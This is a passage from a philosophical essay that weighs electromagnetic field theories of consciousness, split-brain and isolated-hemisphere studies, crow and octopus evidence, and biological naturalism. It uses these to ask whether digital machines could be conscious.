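But the needle points in only one direction, and many different planets could make it point that way. A field adds contributions together, which loses information, just as a total of 5 doesn't reveal whether someone added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* (Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) notes that six numbers fully describe the field at a point, three for its electric part and three for its magnetic part. McFadden denies that a single neuron could hold a whole experience, because its firing rate is just one number, but this objection applies almost as strongly to six numbers. He also points out that a phone can receive a film anywhere within range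 of a Wi-Fi router, but the phone has to collect the signal over time, and he says that kind of integration is not enough.

If the information instead lies in the pattern across the whole field, field theorists have to explain what unites the different points. They usually answer that a field is a single continuous object, whereas a network is a collection of separate ones. Percy and colleagues accept this as a reason to take field theories seriously, but note that physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether fields are fundamental objects.

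If continuity is enough to unite an experience, however, Maria and her neighbour should share one. McFadden himself says that the universe has a single electromagnetic field, and both their brains are part of it. The question of what determines where one experience ends and another begins is called the *boundary problem*. Other theories face it too, but it is especially acute for field theorists because the field they chose for its unity has no gaps.

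### McFadden's active field

McFadden calls his view the conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory. When many neurons fire in step, their fields add up. The combined field acts on channels in the membranes of other neurons and can affect whether a cell already close to firing fires. McFadden identifies consciousness with the information in the part of the field that can influence firing in this way. When neurons fire out of step, their fields largely cancel, so the information they process stays unconscious.

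He applies the theory to learning the piano. At first, small pushes from the field help the right neurons fire at the right time. Connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger, so eventually the pianist can play the piece without the field's help. From then on, paying attention to the fingers tends to spoil the performance.

On this theory the field affects how neurons behave, so the argument about reports does not rule it out. Maria says "that hurt" partly because the field pushed certain neurons towards firing. Like any property that has effects, the field could also help to answer William James's question about evolution. But experiments on brain slices show only that fields influence neurons, not that animals rely on them, and McFadden's theory requires more than a slight influence. If the field is Maria's experience, the differences between seeing red and seeing green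 must affect her speech through it. *Sensing Qualia* (2022) expresses the more common suspicion that the fields are a by-product of thought rather than its cause.

It is also doubtful that the field computes anything by itself. McFadden describes an AND gate in which two transmitters send signals through a field to a receiver. But in his description, the field only adds the signals, and the receiver applies the AND rule. He also compares two thoughts to the waves from two stones thrown into a pond to explain why people can't read and hold a conversation at once. But small waves pass through each other and continue unchanged, so if two thoughts disrupt each other, it must be because of what the neurons do with the combined field.

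McFadden's solution to the boundary problem depends on the strength of the field. He estimates that the field of one firing neuron reaches only about 80 micrometres and affects at most about 200 others, so an experience extends only as far as chains of synchronised neurons carry the pattern. Two people's brains are much too far apart to be joined this way. But on this account, the synchronised neurons seem to do much of the uniting that the theory attributes to the field.

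Percy and colleagues raise three objections to thresholds of this kind. If a field is conscious only when it stands out from the background, extra noise nearby could end an experience without changing the system that had it. Noise also fluctuates, so a field near the threshold would repeatedly gain and lose consciousness, perhaps in some places and not others. An absolute threshold avoids both problems, but its proponents would have to explain why that particular field strength matters.

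### Pockett's patterns

Susan Pockett identifies experiences with certain patterns in the electromagnetic field. She holds that a pattern's shape in space matters, not the information it carries. Percy and colleagues consider her account of how information becomes conscious the most detailed mechanism in any of the 21 field theories they reviewed. The pattern she proposes has layers of charge in the order negative, positive, neutral, positive. It appears in the visual cortex when later feedback reaches the surface layer, but not when signals from the eyes first arrive in the middle layers. Researchers could look for it because Pockett gives a minimum strength and a frequency range of 1 to 100 cycles per second.

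The argument about reports counts against her theory. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* describes consciousness in her theory as an epiphenomenon, and Percy and colleagues leave the theory out of their closer comparison partly for this reason. An experience that is identical to a field can have effects, since, as *Mental causation* (2024) points out, fields have observable effects on material objects. The problem is the further claim that these effects play no part in behaviour, not the identity itself. If that claim is right, Maria would call her coffee painfully hot whether or not her cortex contained the right pattern, as she would with or without carbon-12. Pockett can accept this as an epiphenomenalist, or she can let the pattern influence speech, which would bring her view close to McFadden's.

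In *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics* (2014), Adam Barrett objects to earlier field theories, including Pockett's and McFadden's. He says they imply that if surgeons cut every outgoing connection from a slab of cortex that was producing an experience, the person could still report the experience, because the field would carry it across the cut. A weak field that fades within a fraction of a millimetre does seem unlikely to carry a detailed description of, say, a red ball. However, McFadden's reliance on chains of synchronised neurons suggests that he need not expect the field to do this.

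### Jones, Hunt and the differences between the senses

*Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* (2023), by Mostyn Jones and Tam Hunt, compares McFadden's theory with Pockett's. In *Are Qualia Computations or Substances?*, Jones and LaRock argue that the circuits for different senses are quite similar, whereas a colour and a sound feel nothing alike, so they doubt that the circuits' computations explain the difference. They suggest that qualia are physical substances in the brain, including sensory detectors and the continuous field these create, and that computations may only adjust the qualia.

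It is hard to see how the field helps here, because the same six quantities describe it in the visual and auditory cortex. The fields in the two areas are therefore at least as alike as the circuits. If the explanation comes from the detectors instead, the theory is partly about chemistry.

Hunt gives the field a larger role. In Scientific American, he suggests that field effects, and not neural firing, may be the primary mechanism of consciousness and thought. With Jonathan Schooler, he has also proposed that parts of a system combine into one conscious whole when they resonate together, and that the slowest frequency they share determines how far the whole extends. In this version the field affects what the brain does, so the argument about reports doesn't rule it out. This version also makes the boldest prediction, which is that cancelling the brain's fields should badly damage thought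 even if every synapse still works.

### Could topology set the boundary?

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy look for the boundary in the field's *topology*, the features of a shape that stay the same when it bends or stretches without tearing. A soap bubble can wobble or grow a thin neck and still be one bubble. If the neck pinches shut, there are two, and no observer has to choose a threshold to count them. Similarly, a change in topology could separate one region of the field from the rest, so that each has its own experience.

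This answers all three of Percy and colleagues' objections to thresholds. It also gives spatial arrangement an unusual role, because distance matters only if it changes how the field divides. But a precise boundary may still be the wrong one. A field can contain many closed regions and vortices, and the theory must explain why one of them, roughly the size of the relevant part of a brain, should be a person.

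It is harder to say whether the boundary affects anything. Percy and colleagues want the topology to shape the results of a system's computation and to be available to the system itself. However, the force on a charge depends on the strength of the field where the charge is, so the forces on nearby neurons could be almost the same just before the neck closes and just after. One subject would have become two, but the neurons that control speech might have no difference to respond to. The proposal survives the argument about reports only if a change in topology comes with a change in the field large enough to affect firing.

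### Magnetic pulses and weak currents

Researchers can change the field in a person's brain and ask what the person notices. In *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, a coil beside the head produces a brief magnetic pulse. The pulse creates an electric field in the cortex, which makes neurons fire. A pulse over area V5 can briefly stop someone from seeing movement. A pulse over the primary visual cortex can produce something like blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

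McFadden counts such effects as evidence for his theory, partly because he thinks the pulses produce fields about as strong as the brain's own. He is probably wrong about the electric field. A magnetic pulse can make resting neurons fire, which takes at least 50 volts per metre by Lindahl and Århem's estimate. According to CEMI, fields of only 2 to 4 volts per metre are strong enough to influence neurons. So the effects of magnetic pulses mostly show that vision changes when researchers force neurons to fire, which nobody disputes.

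Weak alternating currents are a better test because they produce fields closer to the brain's own. Poom cites a study in which researchers applied currents of 40 cycles per second to the visual cortex in antiphase, so that the current peaked in one place when it was at its lowest in another. This biased which of two ways people saw an ambiguous display. Researchers can also make the brain's alpha rhythm, which repeats about ten times a second, follow an outside rhythm. People's chance of detecting a stimulus then depends on when in the cycle it arrives, and the best and worst moments would be only about 50 milliseconds apart.

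This evidence is modest because the current changed how people saw something that was already ambiguous, and Poom doesn't say how large the effects were or whether other laboratories repeated them. Current applied to the scalp also reaches the eyes and skin, where it can cause flickers and tingling. These sensations could explain some of the effects people report, so a convincing study has to show that stimulating the eyes or skin alone doesn't produce the same result.

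Even a large and reliable effect would leave the main question open. Let ΔF be the change in the field, ΔN the resulting change in firing and ΔE the change in experience. For small changes, we can write

ΔE = aΔF + bΔN, with ΔN = cΔF.

Here a is the field's direct contribution to experience, b is the contribution of firing, and c is the field's effect on firing. Combining the two equations gives

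ΔE = (a + bc)ΔF.

An experiment that changes only the applied field can at best measure a + bc. Its data therefore fit both the computational functionalist's view that a is zero, with the whole effect coming from bc, and the field theorist's view that a is not zero.

Correlations in the brain's natural activity have a similar weakness. McFadden describes an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. Firing in two early visual areas didn't match what the monkeys perceived, but slow changes in the local field did. Synaptic currents also contribute to the field, so these changes may simply have reflected signals arriving from elsewhere in the brain. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that perception occurs in the field rather than in the firing.

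### Why scanners don't disrupt consciousness

People can think normally inside an MRI scanner, which seems to refute these theories. The scanner's main magnet often has a strength of 3 teslas, trillions of times stronger than the brain's magnetic field just outside the head.

McFadden replies that evolution and development have tuned the brain to its own signals. He says external fields are incoherent, so they might disrupt thoughts but can't form them. He adds Pockett's observation that external fields barely affect the brain's electrical rhythms, presumably because their frequency and strength don't match. His reply explains why a scanner doesn't put thoughts into people's heads, but not why such a strong field doesn't disrupt the thoughts they already have. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021) mentions another reply, that conductive fluid protects the brain. The fluid does weaken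 external electric fields, but it doesn't block a steady magnetic field, or the scanner couldn't produce an image.

The difference between static and changing fields provides a better answer. The force on a charge q moving at velocity v is

F = q(E + v × B),

where E is the electric field and B the magnetic field. A static magnetic field therefore pushes only on moving charges, and ions drift through the brain's fluid very slowly. In an electric field of 1 volt per metre, an ion drifts at roughly 0.00000005 metres per second. A magnet of 3 teslas then pushes on it no harder than an electric field of 0.00000015 volts per metre would, which is millions of times weaker than the field already moving it. A changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which pushes on charges whether they are moving or not. That is why a brief pulse from a coil can make a thumb twitch and a scanner's main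 magnet can't.

This is a good defence of McFadden, whose theory concerns fields that affect firing, but it doesn't help Pockett as much. If an experience is a pattern in the field, changing the field might change the experience even if no neuron responds. She can answer that her patterns are electrical and that a uniform magnetic field adds no electrical pattern. A scanner also switches weaker magnetic fields on and off while it takes an image, but often hundreds of times a second, which is above her range of 1 to 100. So the scanner doesn't refute her theory either, but only because she specifies which features of the field matter.

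### Cancelling the field

To measure the field's direct contribution, researchers would have to change the field while keeping the neurons' firing the same. Pockett has proposed such an experiment, which Percy and colleagues describe as using voltage clamps outside the cells to cancel the local field without disrupting the firing.

A version with two stages would be more informative. Maria looks at a red disc while researchers record the firing and the field in a patch of her visual cortex. They show her the disc again, cancel the field in that patch, and let the neurons respond however they do. Then they keep the field cancelled but correct each neuron until its firing matches the recording. (No current device could do this, since the field varies over less than a tenth of a millimetre.)

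| | Field cancelled, firing free to change | Field cancelled, firing restored |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden | Her experience changes, and probably her report | Her experience changes, but she reports red |
| Pockett, if the field is idle | She loses the experience but reports red | She loses the experience but reports red |
| Computational functionalist | Her experience changes only if the processing does | She sees and reports red, if the corrections preserve the computation |

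The first stage would test McFadden's theory. If Maria noticed nothing and did just as well on difficult visual tasks, he would have to give up the claim that the field guides what she says and does. The second stage can't settle whether the field is her experience. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she says "red" on every view in the table. She would be in the same position as the patient with Chalmers's switch.

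If she said instead that the red had gone, functionalists would be surprised, but they would suspect, probably correctly, that cancelling the field had affected neurons outside the patch. Percy and colleagues mention a proposal by Joachim Keppler with the same limitation. He suggests surrounding small columns of cortex with perfectly conducting plates, which he thinks would stop a person from consciously feeling a touch without affecting neural activity. But if neural activity stayed the same, the person would still say that she felt the touch.

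Poom defends field theories against the old experiments with metal and mica by arguing that normal behaviour can be unconscious, as in blindsight. That is possible, but Sperry's cats could tell difficult patterns apart, whereas people with blindsight are usually poor at seeing detail. And if Poom is right that skilled behaviour shows so little about experience, the effects of stimulation on behaviour can't be strong evidence for field theories either.

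### What field theories predict about digital computers

Most defenders of field theories think that consciousness isn't a computation. A computer can calculate, at least approximately, how a field behaves without producing it. Percy and colleagues examine three of the more developed theories: McFadden's, Keppler's, and one by Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts, who link experience to the fields of temporary groups of neurons. All three rule out complex consciousness in modern digital computers, whose designers damp or shield the fields and don't use the quantum effects that Keppler's theory requires.

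The threshold of 2 to 4 volts per metre doesn't directly apply to a chip, because McFadden derived it from what affects human neurons. Percy and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a system's field changes what any of its working parts do. Engineers try to prevent this in digital chips, since a stray field that flipped a bit would be a fault.

Other machines that might qualify, according to Percy and colleagues, include computers that calculate with waves, networks of light-based oscillators and some chips modelled on neurons. McFadden thinks researchers at the University of Sussex may have built a suitable device by accident. They used artificial selection to develop a circuit that could distinguish two musical tones. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked, but some of the parts it needed weren't wired to the input or output. According to McFadden, the researchers concluded that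 the circuit had come to use electromagnetic coupling with a radio they listened to while they worked.

He also linked consciousness to general intelligence, and wrote in 2020 that conventional computers showed no sign of either. One of his examples of general intelligence was working out how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle wheel. Language models on digital hardware now answer such questions easily, and Percy and colleagues report that in a five-minute test in 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did an actual human. This counts against the claim that these abilities need a field, though it doesn't show that such a model feels anything.

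Suppose a digital computer simulated Maria's neurons and her brain's electromagnetic field accurately enough to say "that hurt" whenever she would. McFadden would have to say the report was false, even though the simulated field helped produce it in the same way that the real field helps produce Maria's reports. Pockett's theory has the stranger consequence that a block of electrodes holding the right pattern of charge would have an experience without computing anything, while the simulation would have none of Maria's experiences.

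## Patients and animals whose brains are arranged differently

Researchers can't scatter a living person's neurons to see whether experience survives, but they can study brains that surgery, illness or evolution has left with parts missing, disconnected from one another or unusually arranged. If such a brain still has experience, experience doesn't require the feature that the brain lacks. Most people with such brains can report what they see and feel. For crows, octopuses and isolated pieces of cortex, researchers have to rely on trained responses, signs of pain or electrical recordings.

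### Hemispheres side by side but disconnected

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. This operation, called a *callosotomy*, leaves the hemispheres side by side but cuts their main connection, whereas the scientists in Zuboff's story move the hemispheres apart and try to preserve the signals between them.

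Tests of these "split-brain" patients work because each hemisphere deals mostly with the opposite hand and the opposite half of the visual field. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak. If a word appears briefly to the left of where a patient is looking, it reaches the right hemisphere, and the patient typically says they saw nothing. But their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out the matching object. In *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues describe a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. Michael Miller, who studies such patients, told UC Santa Barbara that a patient with a comb in their left hand will run it through their hair when asked to use whatever they are holding.

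The right hemisphere seems to understand words and act on them without the left hemisphere knowing, which suggests that two subjects now share one head. Other tests show more unity. Patients can report, with either hand or in words, whether and where a flash appeared anywhere in their visual field. They can also judge whether two lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. Yet most can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same. Outside the laboratory they behave normally and say they feel unchanged.

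Researchers disagree about what produces this unity. Surgeons leave many connections below the cortex intact, and these may carry some information between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, and may pick up cues from tiny eye or face movements that the other produces. There could be two subjects who coordinate well, or one subject whose experience is poorly integrated, like a film with the sound out of sync. De Haan and his colleagues, who include people on both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet settle the question.

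They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity. Researchers would decode the choice from each hemisphere separately. Over 40 trials, two independent choosers should agree about 10 times by chance. A result near 10 would be good evidence of two subjects. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because the hemispheres might have the same habits or influence each other through the remaining connections.

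Whether a split brain contains one subject or two, it offers little support for the view that closeness unites experience. If it contains two, closeness is not enough to make them one. If it contains one, the surviving connections are a better explanation than closeness, which doesn't explain why information about a flash's location crosses between the hemispheres when information about its shape does not.

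### A centimetre of spared fibres

More recent work compares patients whose hemispheres are equally close but differently connected. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, 2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut and one, BT, who still had about 1 cm of its rearmost part, the splenium. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate either that finger or the matching finger on the other hand. The second task requires information to cross between the hemispheres.

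| Patient | Age when tested | Corpus callosum | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand | Objects named by touch, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 28 | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | 18 | completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | 52 | completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | 60 | completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

TJ did only one naming trial with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing in it, although she located every touch correctly with that hand. BT could also say how many fingers someone held up on his left, and he correctly compared the numbers on his two sides in 9 of 10 trials. The researchers had expected him to fail the touch tests because anatomists think the splenium mainly carries visual information.

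The numbers are small, and the scoring makes the contrast look slightly cleaner than it was. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, when guessing would give about one. The researchers counted this as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). BT also had about six years to recover before they first tested him, compared with 6 to 34 months for the others. But time alone probably doesn't explain his results, because earlier patients with complete cuts still had trouble many years after surgery.

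Brain scans support the behavioural results. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some callosal fibres left, even when only 1 cm of splenium remained. Complete cuts severely disrupted this coordination.

BT's hemispheres are presumably no closer together than TJ's, so proximity can't explain why he could pass information between them and she couldn't. The signals also don't seem to need their usual route. Some people born with a malformed corpus callosum can pass information about touch between the hemispheres, and researchers have found that their brains have unusual tracts crossing through the midbrain and lower forebrain.

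This is good evidence that connection matters more than closeness for sharing information across the brain. It doesn't show that closeness is unnecessary, because BT has both. It bears on the unity of experience only if experience goes with the ability to use and report information, which some theorists deny. It hardly tests ephaptic coupling, because its effects mostly fade within a millimetre and most of the cortex in one hemisphere is centimetres from the other.

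### Brains with less tissue or an unusual shape

*Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet et al., 2007) describes a 44-year-old civil servant who went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. Scans showed that hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid, had enlarged the hollow spaces in his brain until only a thin layer of tissue remained against the skull. Surgeons had first fitted a drain when he was six months old. He was married with two children, and his IQ was 75 (84 verbal, 70 nonverbal).

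Pelczar cites this case as evidence that normal human cognition requires surprisingly little brain tissue. That seems too strong. About 95% of people score above 75, and the researchers didn't measure how much tissue the man had lost. Slowly rising pressure can squeeze and stretch tissue as well as destroy it, so he may have had many more neurons than the scans suggest.

Nobody tested whether he was conscious, but he had a job and a family and could describe his symptoms, which is the usual evidence we have about other people. The distances and directions between his brain regions must have been very different from those in other people, so the case suggests that consciousness tolerates large changes in the brain's overall shape. A defender of spatial arrangement could reply that his experience was unusual too, and that he couldn't have known because he had had the condition since infancy.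 But then the large-scale arrangement would affect only what experience is like, and would not be necessary for having any. However, the arrangement within each small patch of his cortex may have been fairly normal.

People can also live with one hemisphere. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery between the ages of three months and eleven years. The six had good language skills, and the remaining hemisphere contained the same main networks as a typical brain, with stronger connections between them. Cassander wanted the two hemispheres to keep facing each other, which is impossible in people who have only one.

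### Isolated cortex

Surgeons often cut a diseased hemisphere's connections and leave it in the skull instead of removing it, an operation called a *hemispherotomy*. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* contrasts this with a callosotomy, after which each hemisphere still receives signals from the senses and controls muscles. An isolated hemisphere has a blood supply but almost no neural connection to the outside world. If it had experiences, it could never report them, and it would be what some researchers call an "island of awareness".

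Researchers therefore look for electrical signs of consciousness. One is the *spectral exponent*, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. Over a wide range, power follows approximately

P(f) ∝ f^α,

where f is frequency and α is the exponent, normally a negative number. If α is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power. If α is −3, doubling the frequency reduces the power to an eighth. Slow waves dominate in the second case, as they do in deep sleep and under some anaesthetics.

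*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced strong waves of less than 2 cycles per second, and its spectral exponent fell to values typical of deep sleep, deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. The connected hemisphere's exponent was typical of wakefulness. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues had already argued from brain imaging that the isolated hemisphere is less conscious, in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020).

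Isolated hemispheres retain activity in the default-mode network, a group of areas that are active together when a person rests or daydreams. This seems to be evidence of experience, but it is weak, because Justin Vincent and colleagues (2007) found similar patterns in deeply anaesthetised monkeys. The slow waves are better evidence against experience, though not conclusive. Scientists tested the spectral exponent on whole people, many of whom could later say whether they had experienced anything. An isolated hemisphere might be an exception, and researchers could not check by asking it.

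If the electrical signs are right, isolated cortex can lose consciousness while its neurons keep their places, their blood supply and most of their local connections, even when the other hemisphere is awake. This counts against the view that the arrangement of neurons is enough for consciousness, but not against the more common view that it is necessary. Field theorists can point out that the isolated cortex has a different field, and computational functionalists can point out that it no longer performs the same computation.

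### Crows and octopuses

Most of the human cortex has six layers. Birds don't have a six-layered cortex, so they can help to show whether consciousness needs one.

In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint shape on a screen. After a delay, a coloured cue told the crow whether to answer by moving its head or by keeping still. The crow couldn't prepare its answer until it saw the cue, so activity before then was not just the start of a movement. The researchers recorded single neurons in a part of the forebrain that birds use for complex tasks. The neurons' first response mainly followed the brightness of the shape, but their later activity predicted whether the crow would report seeing it, even across trials in which the shape was equally faint.

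Neurons in monkeys behave similarly to those in crows, and people given comparable tasks say they consciously saw some of the faint stimuli. The case for crow consciousness is a reasonable analogy with these people, but the crows' neurons could instead have been storing an unconscious decision about whether a shape was there.

Birds lack the six layers of mammalian cortex, but Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls and found similar repeated, column-like circuits in the sensory parts of the forebrain. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) found that comparable circuits in birds and mammals develop from different regions and at different times, which suggests that they evolved separately. A functionalist would expect the same useful circuit to evolve twice. But crows provide no evidence that a brain can be conscious with its neurons far apart,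 because songbirds (including crows) and parrots have more densely packed neurons than mammals do.

The octopus has a more dispersed nervous system, with roughly two-thirds of its about 500 million neurons in its arms. German Sumbre and colleagues (2001) found that an arm disconnected from the brain still extended normally when they stimulated it, so the arms control much of their own movement.

The best evidence that octopuses feel anything concerns pain. Robyn Crook (2021) injected dilute acid into an arm, and the animals afterwards avoided the chamber where they had been injected. They also preferred a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. Animals injected with salt water showed neither preference. A reflex could make an octopus pull away from acid, but could not make it choose a different chamber later. Crook also recorded signals travelling from the arm towards the brain,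 and these stopped when she applied the anaesthetic.

These results make octopus pain plausible but don't show where in the animal it occurs. The arms might contribute to the octopus's experience, have experiences of their own or, like a human spinal cord, process signals without feeling anything. If all the experience is in the central brain, the octopus is not an example of a scattered mind. Schwitzgebel's supersquids don't raise this problem because he stipulates that their limbs do part of their thinking.

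### The combination nobody has observed

Humans, crows and octopuses all process information with living neurons. Pelczar quotes a post in which Block calls it foolish to think this unimportant, since the only systems we are sure are sentient convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. In the terms of Chandaria and colleagues, Block treats biology as a *direct* constraint on consciousness, because he thinks the biology itself may matter, and Cao treats it as an *indirect* one, because she thinks only biology can perform the functions consciousness requires. Either view would explain why every animal we consider conscious has neurons. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) raises much the same doubt about the global workspace as Block did: experiments on people can't show whether a workspace is enough for consciousness by itself or only as part of an organism.

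Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, discuss a more formal version, which they attribute to N. Ganesh's *The meta-problem of computational functionalism* (2026), a Substack preprint. Two variables are *collinear* if they always vary together. For example, someone who only ever drinks coffee with sugar can't tell from experience which of the two keeps them awake. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Ganesh argues that the right computation and the right physical conditions are collinear in every case where we can confidently attribute consciousness. Because nobody can measure consciousness directly, no further observation can show which of the two it depends on.

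We can test this by including cases where consciousness is absent.

| System | Right computation | Living brain | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake person | yes | yes | yes |
| Person under deep anaesthesia | no | yes | no |
| Rock | no | no | presumably not |
| Digital simulation of a person's brain | yes | no | disputed |

An anaesthetised person has a living brain without the right computation, so the two aren't perfectly collinear if the physical condition is just living tissue. But a weaker form of Ganesh's main point still counts against computational functionalism: observing animals can't show that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. Let C be consciousness, P the right computation and B a living brain, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first three rows fit both C = P and C = P × B, which give different results only for the simulation, the case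 in dispute.

Ganesh also claims that anyone who applies rigorous inductive methods to this evidence will accept computational functionalism, whether or not it is true. One of these methods favours the shortest description that fits the data. In the table, C = P is shorter than C = P × B. But a biologist could define N as the kind of neural activity that stops under anaesthesia, and C = N would be just as short. The result is not inevitable, because it depends on which properties we name before we start.

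According to Bishop and Nasuto, Ganesh adds that the apparent evidence that consciousness can occur in different materials is circular. People count machines as conscious because the machines perform the right computation, and then cite them as evidence that computation is enough. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues that way, but many computational functionalists rely on replacement thought experiments instead. Those have their own problems, but they don't start by assuming that any machine is conscious.

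The collinearity argument is also a problem for Bishop and Nasuto's own view. They think that consciousness depends on *metabolic organisation*, an organism's continual production and maintenance of its own parts. They ask computational functionalists for evidence that computation is sufficient, but they have no observational evidence that metabolism is necessary. Every confirmed conscious being has had a metabolism, but every one has also lived in the solar system, and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that consciousness is possible elsewhere. We dismiss location because we can't see how it would make a difference. Metabolism deserves more attention because it affects how neurons work, but that reason comes from what we know about mechanisms, not from the correlation.

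These cases only partly separate spatial arrangement from processing. Some creatures that are conscious or probably conscious lack six cortical layers, a normal overall brain shape or a second hemisphere. But in all of them, including the octopus, neurons lie a fraction of a millimetre from their neighbours. No patient or animal yet described has kept the processing but lost this close spacing.

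## Evidence for chemical and biological requirements

Every animal that seems conscious is alive and has neurons that signal to one another partly with chemicals. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think facts like these explain why a computer running the right program might feel nothing. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* groups Ned Block, Anil Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith and John Searle together as biological naturalists, although they disagree about which biological property matters.

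The two versions of biological naturalism in Schwitzgebel's dilemma need different kinds of evidence. Rosa Cao argues that consciousness needs biology *to perform the function*, which engineers can test by trying to build a substitute. The other version holds that consciousness needs biology *in addition to the function*. No engineering success could refute that claim, so its defenders need other evidence to support it.

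### Ruling out conscious machines

Seth sometimes writes as if AI could be conscious only if computational functionalism were true. Saad objects to this in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, as Leonard Dung and David Reichert had in their published replies to Seth. Several alternatives to computational functionalism, some functionalist and some not, also allow conscious machines.

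By Saad's reasoning, then, rejecting computational functionalism is not enough. Someone who wants to rule out conscious machines on biological grounds has to defend two further claims:

1. Nothing is conscious without a certain biological property, B.
2. No machine can have B.

It is hard to find a property B that plausibly matters to consciousness and that machines could not have. Machines clearly aren't made of cells that descend from other cells, but it is difficult to see why a cell's ancestry should affect whether an organism feels pain. Pumping real ions across a membrane might well matter, but engineers could perhaps build a machine that does it.

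Most biological naturalists don't go as far as the second claim. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) lists Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Block among the theorists who think AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all.

### Block and the comb jellies

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Block suggests that consciousness may depend on electrochemical signalling. At a chemical synapse, an electrical impulse makes one neuron release a transmitter, which crosses a gap and changes the voltage of the next neuron. At an electrical synapse, current flows directly from cell to cell.

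Block compares animals that have purely electrical nervous systems with animals that have electrochemical ones. Genetic evidence from 2023 suggests that the ancestors of comb jellies, which are transparent sea creatures, were the first to split off from all other animals. Sponges are the main alternative, but they have no neurons. Block describes a comb jelly's nervous system as purely electrical except where it meets the sense organs. Insects, mammals and every other plausible candidate for consciousness have electrochemical nervous systems. Block finds it suggestive that the purely electrical kind never led to complex behaviour or, as far as anyone can tell, to experience.

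This is weak evidence because it compares only one purely electrical lineage with the rest, and comb jellies differ from insects and mammals in many other ways. Jellyfish also never developed complex brains, even though they have chemical synapses. Chemical synapses may also have spread because they let one neuron inhibit another and because they change strength with experience, which is how animals learn. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block considers this explanation too. He admits that some electrical synapses can inhibit, but says that learning in organic brains requires chemical ones.

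If learning is the reason complex animals have chemical synapses, the comparison is evidence about learning, not experience. Learning also doesn't require chemical synapses, since an artificial neural network learns by adjusting numbers that stand in for synaptic strengths. So the proposal seems to fail as a claim about function, at least for inhibition and learning, and Block has to claim that chemistry matters apart from its function.

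*Does consciousness require biology?* responds much as the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau does, with the question "Where's the mechanism?" A commenter under the post noted that psychedelic drugs resemble neurotransmitters and can dramatically change what people perceive. The blogger replied that these drugs also change which neurons fire, and that anything affecting experience seems to have to do so through firing. Block suggests the changing mixture of ions between neurons as a possible mechanism, but he can't say why it would feel like anything. He thinks that if biology is crucial, explaining why will take a breakthrough. The blogger asks how anyone would know when they had found it.

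In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that he considers a biological requirement equally plausible but has no really strong evidence for it. He compared consciousness to freezing. A computer can simulate a liquid turning into a crystal without anything in the computer freezing. However, a computer that carries out the steps of an argument is arguably reasoning, and Block thinks we don't know which of these consciousness resembles. That seems right, but it doesn't refute computational functionalism. We know that computing isn't enough for freezing because we know what freezing is, and we have no comparable account of experience.

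Block also thinks that the choice between roles and realizers affects how we compare machines with simple animals. A sophisticated AI system looks like a better candidate for consciousness than an insect if we go by computational roles, but a worse one if we go by biological realizers. The blogger objects that neuroscientists find plenty of computation in the brains of ants, and that most functionalists care about the type of computation, not the amount. A functionalist could therefore consistently rank an ant above a chatbot.

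### Seth and the work of staying alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. The most important predictions concern the body and help regulate it, because an animal dies if its temperature or blood sugar goes too far out of range. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are how we experience this regulation, and that the underlying drive to stay alive extends down to single cells, which continually produce their own components.

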